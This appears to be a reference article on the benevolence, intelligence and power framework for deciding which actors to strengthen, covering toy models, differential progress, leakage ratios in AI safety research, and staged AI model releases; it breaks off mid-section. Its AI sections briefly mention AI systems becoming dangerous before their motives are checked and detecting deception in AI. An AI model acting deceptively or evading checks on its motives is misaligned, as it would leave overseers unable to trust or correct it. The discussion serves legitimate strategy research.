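# The benevolence, intelligence and power (BIP) framework for deciding which actors to strengthen

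## What the framework is for and what its three terms mean

The benevolence, intelligence and power (BIP) framework is a set of rules of thumb for deciding which people and institutions to strengthen, and in what respect. Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain proposed it in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (2020), published on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money. They think most attempts to improve the long-term future work by changing what somebody else does. A briefing changes what a policymaker knows and a scholarship changes what a student can do, but whether either change is good depends on the person who receives it. They mainly claim that better values are almost always worth promoting, while extra intelligence or power helps only if the actor who gets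 it is already good enough in other ways. They support this with argument and examples, but the framework has not been tested empirically.

The two wrote the post for Convergence Analysis, a research group that Shovelain ran with David Kristoffersson. Convergence Analysis started in 2017 as a collaboration on strategy for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. (It later relaunched as a ten-person institute with a focus on AI scenarios.)

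Aird and Shovelain intended the framework for two uses. Someone who wants to improve the long-term future can use it to find ways to do so. Someone who is about to do something large and unusual, for whatever reason, can use it to check for effects on the future that they might otherwise miss. Aird and Shovelain give the examples of founding an organisation, running a workshop for AI researchers, choosing a career, giving away more than a thousand dollars, and publishing an article that many people will probably read. The check can change how a person carries out an action as well as whether they go ahead. For instance, the workshop organiser might decide to invite only researchers who work on AI safety.

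The framework's measure is the *expected value* of the long-term future, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A hypothetical grant with a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 200 units of harm will probably turn out fine, but its expected value is 9 minus 20, or minus 11, so by this measure it is a bad grant. Nobody can estimate such numbers with any confidence for the distant future, because that would require long-range predictions about complex, unprecedented events. Aird and Shovelain therefore offer heuristics as a middle way between endless analysis and acting at random.

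The BIP framework assumes that the long-term future is the thing to improve. The paper doesn't argue for this assumption and acknowledges in a footnote that one can reasonably doubt it. The framework defines benevolence by reference to the long-term future, so a reader who cares mainly about people alive today could keep the three-part structure but would have to sort actors differently.

BIP also has an older neighbour, the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework, which people in effective altruism use to compare whole problems, such as malaria and nuclear war. Importance is how much better the world would be if the problem went away, tractability is how easily the problem yields to effort, and neglectedness is how little effort already goes into it. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy,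 according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later published a quantitative version by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. In that version:

- importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved;
- tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources;
- neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that one extra person or dollar brings.

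Multiply the three and the percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar.

ITN is for choosing a problem, and BIP is for judging a change in an actor. In the comments under the post, Aird recommends using them together, first asking how valuable it would be to change this actor in this way, then how hard the change is to bring about and how many people are already working on it. Aird guesses, for example, that far more people already work on making others empathetic and peace-loving than on making them care about beings in the distant future. Both count as raising benevolence, but an extra person would probably add more by working on concern for the distant future.

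### Benevolence

In this framework, an *actor* can be one person, a small or large group, an organisation (a charity, a business or a state, for example) or even the whole human species. An actor's *benevolence* is how well its moral beliefs or values fit the goal of making the long-term future better in expectation. People score higher if they value altruism as well as their own interests, and if they count future generations as well as the living.

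Aird and Shovelain give a rough ranking, from most to least benevolent:

1. a person whose only motive is completely impartial altruism, and who gives welfare and suffering the same weight wherever and whenever they occur
2. a person whose motives are mostly altruistic and mostly impartial
3. a typical person, partly self-interested and partly guided by common-sense morality
4. an unusually mean or selfish person
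5. terrorists, dictators and active sadists

For the bottom of the list, they cite the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), which links some of the worst catastrophes in history to dictators with strong narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits.

Benevolence in this sense is narrower than kindness. A devoted parent and good neighbour who never thinks about anyone born after 2100 ranks around the middle of the list, below a rather cold person who gives every future life full weight. The ranking is only approximate. Aird and Shovelain admit that it can be hard to tell how well someone's values fit the goal, because philosophers still disagree about how much happiness, relieving suffering and satisfying preferences each matter. They suggest that taking this uncertainty seriously may itself be part of benevolence, since an actor who does so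 will work harder to find out what to value. They claim only that some differences are clear and large enough to act on.

Benevolence does not cover an actor's plans for achieving its goals. Aird and Shovelain give the example of two people who sincerely want to benefit future generations. One donates to reduce existential risk, and the other donates to campaigns against nuclear power. The example assumes that these campaigns are a harmful mistake, though Aird and Shovelain say they don't mean to argue against them here. The two donors may be equally benevolent, because they want the same thing for the same reasons, even though one has a better plan for getting it. In philosophical terms, benevolence depends only on terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, and not on instrumental goals, which a person wants as a means to something else.

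The ranking is not entirely consistent with this rule. It puts all terrorists at the bottom, but by the definition, a terrorist who sincerely believes that a bombing campaign will save future generations has decent values and a catastrophically bad plan. The definition is the better guide, and the ranking is most useful as a quick picture of the range.

### Intelligence

The two donors differ in *intelligence*, by which Aird and Shovelain mean the intellectual abilities and empirical beliefs that help an actor make and carry out plans in line with its values. This is much broader than what an IQ test measures, and includes knowledge of the world, problem-solving, the ability to learn, good forecasting and the ability to coordinate with others. The anti-nuclear donor may have heard a lot of misinformation about reactors, may struggle to follow a long technical argument, or may follow the argument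 well but not question it. All of these count as lower intelligence in this framework, but they call for different remedies.

Intelligence also shows in the details of a plan. Two people may both want to reduce existential risk, but one worries only about asteroids while the other has looked at the whole range of threats. A person with good intentions may also publish every dangerous use of a technology they can think of, without realizing that the list could help someone do harm.

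Because the definition refers to the actor's own values, the same fact can add more intelligence to one actor than to another. Aird and Shovelain give the example of global priorities research, the study of which problems most deserve attention. Learning about it helps a person who wants to benefit the world far more than a person who wants to get rich, so it raises the altruist's intelligence more. This sounds odd in ordinary English, where a fact makes everyone who learns it equally well informed. A teacher can use this difference between actors to choose material that is of little help to people with bad aims.

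### Power, and why it stays separate

*Power* covers everything non-intellectual that helps an actor carry out its plans, such as wealth, political office, persuasiveness and physical force. It can help someone who wants to reduce existential risk fund projects and win support for policies, but it can also help someone who wants to become a dictator. As with intelligence, how much power a resource brings depends on the plan it is used for.

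Intelligence, like power, helps an actor carry out its plans, and Aird and Shovelain acknowledge that the two could be combined into a single factor, "capability". They keep them separate because a change in intelligence is more likely to change *which* plan an actor picks, while a change in power mostly affects how fast and how far the actor gets with the plan it already has.

Suppose you could give the anti-nuclear donor either a million dollars or a month with good evidence on the harms and benefits of nuclear power. The evidence might lead the donor to drop the campaign and fund something better, while the money would most likely buy a bigger campaign. If the campaign was a mistake, the money would make things worse despite the donor's good intentions. Aird and Shovelain therefore consider intelligence safer to increase than power, at least in an actor with good values. The next section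 covers the nine implications they draw from the framework, which address how good those values need to be.

Intelligence and power are not completely separate, as they acknowledge, because some kinds of power can buy intelligence. Open Philanthropy can spend money on more research analysts to get better at choosing what to fund. If the anti-nuclear donor had spent part of the million on a careful independent review, that spending could have had the same effect as the evidence. But the framework doesn't guarantee that an actor will spend money this way, and an actor who is confident in a bad plan has little reason to.

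Aird and Shovelain illustrate the three terms with a story. You lead a group of people on an island, and all that matters is that everyone reaches a lush forest and stays out of a pit of lava. If you are benevolent, you want the whole group to reach the forest. Otherwise, you may care only about getting there yourself, or even want the others to end up in the lava. Intelligence is knowing where the forest and the lava are and working out a safe path. Power is the charisma to make people follow you, and the stamina and food to finish the walk. A malicious leader is dangerous, but so is a benevolent one who mistakes the lava for the forest, and more food and charisma would only get that leader's group to the lava sooner.

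### Limits and earlier ideas

The three factors overlap, and each covers several different things. A person who becomes kinder and better informed may gain prestige, which is a form of power, so an effort to raise one factor will often change another. Aird and Shovelain offer no scale for measuring any of the three, so users have to make rough comparisons, such as "this applicant seems more altruistic than that one".

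The three terms are even harder to apply to groups, because a group's benevolence, intelligence or power need not be the sum or the average of its members' traits. A company may in effect pursue a goal that is not the main goal of any of its directors, employees or shareholders, so interviewing all of them could still give the wrong idea of what the company will do. Aird and Shovelain say only that such traits may be harder to assess and influence in a group than in a person, which leaves a serious gap in a framework that counts governments and companies as actors.

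The framework is much better suited to actions that influence other people, such as writing a blog post that changes what biotechnology researchers work on, than to direct work, such as designing a vaccine platform. Aird and Shovelain regard this as a minor limitation because they believe most work on the long-term future works by influencing other people anyway. They also suggest that the framework could cover the vaccine platform by treating it as lowering the intelligence and power people need to prevent a pandemic, which in effect strengthens everyone who wants to prevent one. This works but is roundabout, and a direct estimate of the lives the vaccine would save looks more useful. The framework also doesn't account for your personal skills, so you may do more good with an action that suits them than with one the framework favours in the abstract.

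Aird and Shovelain write that the framework's purpose is to set priorities and avoid doing harm. They reject the idea that it sorts people by worth, though sorting them by benevolence and intelligence can easily sound that way. They quote a similar warning from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports that movement, that luck and circumstance explain much of the difference in how much people can contribute.

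That warning accompanied one of the earlier ideas that Aird and Shovelain credit, a three-factor model in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building*. It treats a person's impact as the product of their resources, their dedication and their "realization". Aird and Shovelain also credit a model in a talk by Jade Leung, who helped found the AI policy group GovAI, and a 2019 talk in which Stefan Schubert described three obstacles to doing the most good: people devote too little to moral goals, pursue those goals ineffectively, or have the wrong goals. Schubert expresses each obstacle as a ratio of actual to ideal and multiplies the ratios, so someone who achieves a half, a third and a quarter reaches one twenty-fourth of their potential impact. Aird and Shovelain had not yet seen either talk when they worked out their own version. Schubert asked how people can overcome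 obstacles in themselves, whereas Aird and Shovelain mostly consider whether to strengthen other people, including people whose success would be bad for the world.

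## How to judge whether strengthening an actor would help

Aird and Shovelain draw nine implications from their three terms. They set no order for using them, but the nine fit into a check with five steps:

1. List the actors that the action would affect.
2. For each actor, work out which trait would change, and roughly by how much.
3. Estimate the actor's other two traits.
4. Check whether those traits are good enough for the change to help.
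5. Ask how hard the change is to bring about, and how many people are already working on it.

The implications form a grid, with three for each trait. The numbers below follow the order in the post.

| Trait you raise | Does it help? | Can it do harm? | When is the effect larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | (1) Typically | (2) Very rarely, even if the actor has little intelligence or power | (3) When the actor has more intelligence or power |
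| Intelligence | (4) Often | (5) Yes, below a threshold of benevolence | (6) More benevolence makes it more valuable. More power adds to the good above the threshold and to the harm below it |
| Power | (7) Sometimes | (8) Yes, below a threshold combination of benevolence and intelligence | (9) More benevolence makes it more valuable. More intelligence adds to the good above the threshold and to the harm below it |

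### Who changes, and how

Helping one person often affects others too. A free online guide to biotechnology strengthens everyone who reads it, including people you wouldn't have chosen to strengthen. Aird adds in the comments that if spreading an idea would do harm, the people most likely to spread it are presumably either less benevolent, because they don't mind the harm, or less intelligent, because they don't foresee it. That is a reason not to give them more power, and perhaps not to teach them more.

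It is even harder to control who benefits from a tool that any organisation can use. In *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"*, Lizka V (2021) looks at projects that help institutions of every kind make better decisions. Better methods let benign institutions do more good, but they also let harmful ones do more harm. Lizka V finds it plausible that the average institution has fairly good aims, but also possible that a few, such as the farming industry, cause an overwhelming amount of harm. There is also little reason to expect benign institutions to adopt new tools first, since some very harmful institutions are efficient and some well-meaning ones are slow to change. Someone who builds such a tool should therefore consider everyone likely to use it, not only the intended users.

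A trait is easy to overlook at the second step. Aird and Shovelain list scholarships as a way to raise intelligence, but a scholarship can also bring money, a credential and useful contacts, all of which count as power. So a student who would be safe to teach may still be a poor choice for a prestigious award.

An actor's other two traits affect how much strengthening one trait matters, and sometimes whether it helps at all. Better values matter more in someone who can act on them. Aird and Shovelain would therefore rather see a bioengineering PhD student, a senior civil servant or a millionaire take up impartial altruism than someone with less ability and fewer resources. They infer that the effective altruism movement might focus its outreach somewhat on talented graduate students and successful professionals, though they note that this could make the movement more elitist, or make it look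 that way.

Teaching someone a useful fact about the long-term future does more good if they are rich, well-connected or charismatic, as long as their values are good enough. If they seem to have harmful goals, their wealth and connections are reasons to be especially careful about offering them training. Aird and Shovelain suggest looking for evidence of good values in cover letters and past activities. These are easy to check, but a determined applicant could fake them.

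### The two thresholds

There is no threshold to check before trying to increase an actor's benevolence. Aird and Shovelain would expect a real improvement in someone's values to help, whoever that person is. They suggest funding research in moral philosophy or moral psychology, writing materials that help people weigh different ethical views, and building the effective altruism movement.

Extra intelligence can help an actor with a good plan improve it or carry it out better, and it can help a well-meaning actor with a bad plan realise that the plan is bad. Neither benefit applies to someone whose plans are, in the post's phrase, "well-guided towards bad goals". The clearest cases are terrorists, authoritarians and certain militaries, and teaching them about biotechnology would be harmful.

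A less obvious case is a policymaker who wants a briefing on emerging technologies. Aird and Shovelain think the briefing may do good if the policymaker wants to benefit all countries and generations, but may do harm if the policymaker is somewhat nationalistic or short-sighted. This is quite a high threshold. A somewhat short-sighted politician probably belongs near the middle of the benevolence ranking, so many ordinary officials could fall below the threshold for this subject.

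How benevolent an actor needs to be also depends on what it would learn. If a military cares only about its own interests but isn't sadistic, it might be safe to teach it about global priorities research but unsafe to teach it about biotechnology.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives some support to the idea that ability makes bad people more dangerous. A common checklist for psychopathy has two factors, one covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covering impulsiveness, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. The Center argues that people who score high on cruelty and manipulation but low on impulsiveness are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both, because they can plan and stay out of trouble. The evidence is thin because researchers mostly study psychopaths in prison and rarely study those who never get caught.

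Good values aren't enough to justify giving an actor more power. Two candidates for office might both want to benefit all countries and generations, but one understands the arguments for reducing the risks of new technology, while the other thinks the best way to help is to speed up technological progress as much as possible. Aird and Shovelain would help the first candidate win, but think that helping the second may do harm. The candidates differ in intelligence, like the two donors in the nuclear power example, and winning office would do little to correct the second candidate's mistake.

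Aird and Shovelain apply the same test to grants. They would favour applicants who want to improve the long-term future and show specialist and general knowledge, sound reasoning and an awareness of what could go wrong. Other ways to raise someone's power include helping them invest well, find a high-paying job, meet the right people or speak better in public. Economic growth also raises power, but it strengthens many actors at once, so nobody can restrict it to those above the threshold.

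Aird and Shovelain don't say where either threshold lies. They expect the threshold for power to differ between, say, wealth and political office, and they think it useful just to recognise that thresholds probably exist. That is enough to rule out obvious cases, such as arming a terrorist, but for a borderline politician or company it gives you little help beyond a reason to hesitate.

### Why benevolence comes first

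These thresholds imply that raising an actor's benevolence is the most reliable way to help, followed by raising its intelligence and then its power. Better values help regardless of the actor's intelligence or power. More intelligence helps only if the actor has decent values, and more power helps only if the actor has both decent values and a decent plan. Intelligence ranks above power because evidence might correct the mistakes of actors like the anti-nuclear donor, while more money probably wouldn't.

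This order ranks changes by how likely they are to do harm, not by how much good they do. Aird and Shovelain conflate the two in their conclusion, where they write that improving benevolence may be the most "robustly or substantially" valuable if all three improvements are equally tractable. They usually won't be, which is why the fifth step matters.

A commenter, Marisa Jurczyk, suspected that benevolence might be the hardest of the three traits to raise. Aird replied that raising benevolence should be compared with *good* increases in intelligence and power. It may be easy to run a course that makes people better informed, but reaching only people above the threshold is harder, so benevolence could be easier to raise than good intelligence or power. Aird also expects the difficulty to vary widely within each trait. For example, teaching someone specific facts about the biggest existential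 risks and where to donate is probably easier than improving their critical thinking in general. These are guesses, and Aird says a real answer would need more detailed empirical work.

The Centre for Effective Altruism faced a similar choice in its outreach. It found that making people sympathetic to its ideas seemed harder than making them aware of those ideas, and that doing both was harder still, so it concentrated on informing people who were already fairly sympathetic. In BIP terms, this roughly means finding actors who are already benevolent and raising their intelligence. This is sensible when values are hard to shift, even though intelligence ranks second for robustness.

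### The arrow graphs

Aird and Shovelain also draw their implications as two graphs. In the first, benevolence runs along the bottom and intelligence up the side. The colour at each point shifts from red to green as the expected value of the long-term future rises. Arrows (a vector field) show the direction in which it would be most beneficial for an actor at each point to move, and longer arrows mark moves that matter more.

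No arrow points left, because making an actor less benevolent never helps. The arrows on the left side point down, since an actor with bad values would do less harm if it were less intelligent. Those on the right point up, since more intelligence would help an actor with good values do more good. The arrows get longer towards the top because an actor's values matter more when it can act on them intelligently.

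The second graph shows power on the vertical axis and a "combination of benevolence and intelligence" on the horizontal axis. Aird and Shovelain deliberately leave this combination undefined. The graph is mathematically the same as the first, with different labels. Its arrows point down for actors below the threshold combination, who would do less harm with less power, and up for actors above it.

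The first graph leaves out power. The second includes it but groups malicious actors with well-meaning, misguided ones on the left. These actors call for opposite treatment, because good evidence might correct the misguided actor's views but would make the malicious one more dangerous. Neither graph shows how hard it is to change an actor. The arrow for a dictator may point towards benevolence even if nobody can make the dictator more benevolent. Aird and Shovelain call both graphs rough illustrations and warn against taking the exact positions and colours literally.

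### A worked example

A toy model with made-up numbers makes the thresholds easier to see. It is this reference's own illustration, and Aird and Shovelain did not propose it. It does have precedents in the Centre for Effective Altruism's three-factor model and in the work of Lizka V, who multiplies an institution's value-alignment by the quality of its decisions and by other factors. The formula is:

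V = P × (I × B − k × (1 − I))

V is the actor's effect on the long-term future, and P is its power. B is benevolence, from −1 for the most hostile actor to 1 for the most altruistic, and I is intelligence, from 0 to 1. P multiplies two terms. The first, I × B, represents what the actor achieves on purpose, which is good or bad depending on its values. The second, k × (1 − I), represents the harm it does by blundering, with k set at 0.2.

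Suppose three people apply to a foundation for a single grant that would add one unit of power. The first is an able altruist, with B and I both at 0.8, so the grant would be worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.60. The table also gives the grant's value for the other two applicants, a misguided altruist and an able but hostile applicant. The last two columns show what the foundation would gain by instead improving each applicant's intelligence or benevolence by 0.1, assuming each starts with one unit of power.

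| Applicant | B | I | One more unit of power | 0.1 more intelligence | 0.1 more benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able altruist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Misguided altruist | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Able hostile actor | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.44 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The grant should go to the able altruist. The misguided altruist would do harm with it, but might do good after some training. Raising that applicant's intelligence to 0.5 changes the result from −0.10 to 0.30. An applicant with a benevolence of 0.8 breaks even at an intelligence of 0.2, while one with a benevolence of only 0.2 would need an intelligence above 0.5. In this model, the threshold for power therefore depends on both traits, and an applicant with worse values needs better judgement.

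More intelligence raises V only if B is above −0.2. An actor with a benevolence of −0.1, for example, becomes less harmful as it becomes more intelligent, because it blunders less, but giving it more power does harm however intelligent it is. The −0.2 threshold depends on the assumption that a hostile actor's blunders hurt the rest of the world. If they only spoiled its own plans, the threshold would rise to zero.

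The last column contains no negative numbers, which fits the order of robustness. But for the misguided altruist, 0.1 more intelligence is worth ten times as much as 0.1 more benevolence. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, so the factor of ten means little in itself. Still, the example shows that the safest improvement can be nearly useless. More benevolence adds little here because the applicant already means well but can't act on those intentions.

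In practice the foundation may know that an applicant is able but not what the applicant wants. If the applicant is either the able altruist, with probability *p*, or the able hostile actor, the grant's expected value is 0.60 × *p* − 0.44 × (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above about 42%. If the hostile actor had the lowest possible benevolence (B = −1), *p* would have to be above about 58%. The exact percentages come from invented inputs, but the worse the hostile actor might be, the surer the foundation should be that the applicant is the altruist before it makes the grant.

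### A problem with the ninth implication

According to the ninth implication, power does more harm when given to a more intelligent actor below the threshold. In the toy model, a unit of power given to the hostile applicant, whose intelligence is 0.8, does 0.44 of harm. It would do 0.23 if the applicant's intelligence were 0.1.

The opposite is true for the misguided altruist. If this applicant's intelligence rises from 0.1 to 0.15, it is still below the threshold, but the harm from a unit of power halves from 0.10 to 0.05. Aird and Shovelain should expect this too, since they rank intelligence above power because learning can help a well-meaning actor change course.

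One could defend the ninth implication on the grounds that intelligence, in this framework, includes skill at carrying out a plan as well as skill at choosing one. An activist who learns to run a more effective campaign without questioning its aim will do more damage if the aim is a mistake. The toy model cannot show this because it uses a single number for both skills. So the implication can hold for some well-meaning actors, but only for the kinds of intelligence that leave their plan unchanged.

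The simplest fix is to limit the claim to actors with bad aims. Aird and Shovelain already do this in their example, where they advise particular care about giving money or influence to people who seem highly intelligent and likely to have harmful goals. For someone who means well, it is more useful to ask whether what they learn would make them reconsider the plan or just carry it out better.

The toy model can't be used to test whether better values can ever do harm, because its formula rules that out. Each extra unit of benevolence adds P × I, and neither P nor I can be negative. Lizka V describes a case the formula leaves out, in which an animal welfare group is so incompetent that it turns the public against its own cause. If the group came to focus more on farmed animals, arguably an improvement in its values, it might turn the public against them as well, which could be even worse.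 Lizka V allows for such groups by letting decision quality fall below zero, and guesses that they are rare, have little impact or don't last long, but says this guess could be very wrong.

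## Applying the framework to AI development

Aird and Shovelain take several of their examples from AI. In the simplest, the organiser of a workshop might invite only safety researchers. Attendees will leave with more knowledge and better contacts, so the workshop increases their intelligence and power, and the organiser should care how they will use them.

Aird and Shovelain describe their other examples as more speculative. If faster AI development could raise existential risk, then funding scholarships for AI researchers in general, or giving the general public materials on AI, might make the long-term future worse. So might helping aspiring AI researchers or start-ups in general gain wealth and political influence. Aird and Shovelain don't argue that faster AI development does raise the risk.

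These examples fit the thresholds rather badly. Extra intelligence is supposed to do harm when it serves a bad goal, but a researcher who builds a more capable model in the hope of curing diseases has a good goal. If the work does harm, it is because capable AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that would be true whoever did the work. You could reply that the researcher lacks intelligence in the BIP sense, having failed to see the danger, but then more education might be part of the solution. So the examples depend on a premise about AI as well as a judgement of the people who receive the help. The premise comes from differential progress, an older idea that Aird and Shovelain list among their influences.

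### Which development, and whose hands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the first version of the idea, which he called "differential technological development", in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he argued that people can still affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

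Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later widened this to "differential intellectual progress", because a good outcome from AI might also depend on solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value, which are not technologies in the ordinary sense. They wanted progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe.

In a April 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, Aird widened the idea again, from "differential intellectual progress" to "differential progress". This means prioritizing developments of any kind that reduce risk over those that increase it, where "progress" means any lasting change, good or bad. The spread of democracy or pacifism might be a risk-reducing development, though Aird doesn't claim that either one is. Aird lists economic growth as a possible example of both types because its effect is so disputed.

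Aird tentatively prefers advancing safe developments to blocking risky ones. People like new technology and access to knowledge, so restrictions provoke more resistance, and bans on lines of research have had mixed success. Differential progress is also not always good. Slowing a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve people's lives would count, but could be a mistake.

Differential progress is about which developments to speed up, while BIP is about which actors to strengthen. They often lead to the same answer, as they do for the safety workshop, but they can conflict. Suppose a careful, well-meaning laboratory wants money to train a more powerful model. BIP gives some reason to fund it, but differential progress gives a reason to hesitate, since the money speeds up capability. Or suppose a company that cares only about profit invents a good way to detect deception in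 AI systems. Differential progress favours the work, but BIP raises a concern about the wealth and influence the company will gain from it. Both considerations still count in each case, so a funder might offer the laboratory money for its safety team only, and might pay the company for the detection method without helping it grow in other ways.

### The trajectory model

A geometric model helps show how these two questions fit together. In *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories*, Kristoffersson and Shovelain (2020) describe the world as a point on a graph whose coordinates are its distances from unsafe AI and from safe AI. As technology advances, the point usually moves closer to both. When either distance falls below zero, the world has reached that outcome and stays there. The bad outcome is an existential catastrophe, and the good one is a society with enough wisdom and coordination to protect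 itself from existential risks permanently, perhaps with the help of safe AI.

The model helps locate disagreements. Two researchers might agree on exactly how a safety programme would bend the world's path, but disagree about where the world is now. The programme has time to bend the path if unsafe AI is still far away, but comes too late if unsafe AI is close. Without the graph, the researchers might argue about the programme's effect, on which they already agree.

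Kristoffersson and Shovelain leave the unit of distance open. It could be hours of work, bits of information, computing time, calendar time or a measure based on probability. Speed is separate from distance, since the world might take five years or fifty to travel the same path, and a few sudden insights could move it forward in jumps. The starting point and the path are also uncertain, so a full version would use probability distributions for both, like a random walk that drifts in one direction. They had not built that version, and without a chosen unit and some measurements, nobody can use the graph to tell which outcome is closer.

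The trajectory post came out in February 2020, five months before the BIP post, and neither connects the two models, so joining them is an interpretation. In the combined model, every actor who works on AI pushes the point that represents the world. Benevolence affects which outcome the actor wants, intelligence affects how well it can tell where its push will send the world, and power affects how hard it pushes. adamShimi, who was thinking of leaving distributed computing for AI safety, came close to this idea in a comment, writing that general computing research moves the world faster along its present path, while safety research can change its direction. Kristoffersson agreed that this was the intuition behind the trajectory model. Aird and Shovelain later distinguished power from intelligence in roughly the same way.

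The two coordinates also show more clearly than BIP that a benevolent actor working directly towards safe AI can still bring unsafe AI closer, because much of what it learns is useful for building any kind of AI.

### How much leakage is too much

Ozzie Gooen and Shovelain had tried to quantify this problem five years earlier, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015). They assume that the world needs some further amount of safety research, F, before it can build a safe general AI, meaning one that can do any intellectual task a human can and has values humans would favour. They also assume that it needs some further amount of general AI research, G, before somebody can build an unsafe one. They call F divided by G the *friendliness ratio*. A project's *leakage ratio* is the amount of general AI research it produces for each unit of safety research.

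In their example, 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of general research remain. The friendliness ratio is 10, so a project does net good only if it leaks less than a tenth of a unit of general research for each unit of safety research. Gooen and Shovelain apply this limit to three imaginary projects:

| Project | Safety research per unit of general research | Leakage ratio | Within the limit of 0.1? |
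|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of a rat | 6 | 0.17 | No |
| Mathematics paper | 11 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Technical advocacy for safe AI | 14 | 0.07 | Yes |

The rat simulation produces six times as much safety research as general research and still fails. To see why, suppose it yields 12 units of safety research and 2 of general research. That leaves 1,988 and 198, and the friendliness ratio rises from 10 to about 10.04. For safety to finish first, everyone else must now produce slightly more safety research per unit of general research than before. In symbols, a project that adds *f* units of safety research and *g* units of general research lowers the ratio only if

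(F − f) / (G − g) < F / G,

which simplifies to g / f < G / F. The left side is the project's leakage ratio, and the right side is the limit.

Siebe Rozendal seems to have reached the same rule independently of that paper, in a comment under the trajectory post. Rozendal pointed out that whether a project does good depends on where the field already stands, whereas many researchers would assume it is enough to move the field further towards a good outcome than towards a bad one. In Rozendal's example, the world is 100 steps from safe AI and 10 from unsafe AI. A project that moves it 5 steps towards safe AI and 1 towards unsafe AI leaves distances of 95 and 9. The ratio rises from 10 to about 10.6, so the project has made it harder for safe AI to arrive first. To keep the ratio at 10, it would have needed to move the world 10 steps towards safe AI.

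Rozendal suggested that a funder could refuse any project below that ratio, along with any that has at least a 1% chance of causing a very large step towards unsafe AI. Rozendal doubted that a government could enforce this cheaply while competing with others. Researchers could still apply the rule to themselves, as long as they correct for their likely tendency to overrate their own projects.

Passing the test does not guarantee a safe outcome. In a second model, Gooen and Shovelain imagine a venture that takes responsibility for getting safe AI built first while the rest of the world carries on as usual. The venture has to make up for everyone else's general research as well as its own leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that safe AI still requires 2,000 units of safety research and unsafe AI 200 units of general research, and that the outside world produces 10 units of safety research and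 20 of general research a year. Unsafe AI is then ten years away. Even if the venture leaks nothing, it must produce more than 190 units of safety research a year to finish first. Each unit it leaks per year adds another 10 to that requirement, so a venture that produces 240 units a year must leak fewer than 5. This is a leakage ratio of about 0.02, a fifth of the limit for a single project.

Gooen and Shovelain found their numbers rather depressing, but they saw a way to ease the limit. General research counts as a leak only if it reaches the group that eventually builds the AI, so safety organisations could share risky results with each other, provided the results go no further. The leakage ratio therefore depends on who receives the research. The same paper might have a ratio of 0.17 on the open web and close to zero among a few well-meaning people who can keep a secret. BIP can help with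 choosing those people, but it doesn't quantify how much a result will spread.

### Objections to the race

A commenter, jessicat, thought the model was wrong about how safety research relates to general AI research. Safety research might consist of turning the problem of safe AI into an ordinary AI problem, for example one that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could solve. Any advance in reinforcement learning would then also help build the safe system. The hard part would come afterwards, when safety-minded developers needed powerful general AI methods to build that system and had to keep others from using those methods first.

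Gooen and Shovelain replied that F already includes whatever research such a solution needs. If the solution is easy to find, F is small and leakage matters less. They accepted that the venture would probably have to do some general research, but hoped it would not be much. They thought a complete set of tools for building general AI would be among "the most important and dangerous secrets of all time", and doubted that anyone could keep it secret for more than about twenty years. jessicat responded by splitting the problem into two stages. Leakage would be low while researchers looked for the solution, and then so high that the means to build unsafe AI would almost certainly exist first.

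This position seems to me more damaging to the simple test than the other one in the exchange, because a single limit of 0.1 can't describe both stages.

 

The model also assumes a race in which whichever kind of research is completed first decides the outcome. Gooen and Shovelain called this their most controversial assumption and hoped it was false. If people have a long time to work with a general AI while it develops, they can correct it as they go, and the model isn't very useful. Another commenter replied that the time available might be weeks, months or years, and that a system could become dangerous before a team had finished checking its motives. So far, AI companies have had years to study and restrict a series of increasingly capable models, which counts against the strongest version of the assumption but doesn't show that the final stage of development will be equally slow.

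Others complained that nobody can measure F or G. One critic wrote that research depends on particular insights, some of which will serve both safe and unsafe AI, so it makes little sense to count points as in a video game. A defender compared the model to the Drake equation, which breaks the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy into factors that are mostly unknown but worth asking about. This comparison supports using the model as a list of questions, but it doesn't show that a real funder could apply the figure of 0.1 as a limit.

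In a 2023 comment on the trajectory post, nathanhb made the more practical objection that every route to safe AI passes through a long period in which a greedy person could give a capable system internet access and tell it to make money. On this view, choosing research projects with low leakage would not prevent that and might distract people from governance. Somebody also has to decide who may use the systems that already exist.

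### Who gets access to which model

AI companies now make such decisions with every major release. There is no sign that the companies below drew on BIP, or that the think tank Forethought did in its advice on a related question. What follows is this report's own application of the framework to the companies' choices.

In June 2026, Anthropic began selling one underlying model in two versions, as described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was released generally, with safeguards that pass queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. The safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, but they act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos was released to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some of the safeguards lifted.

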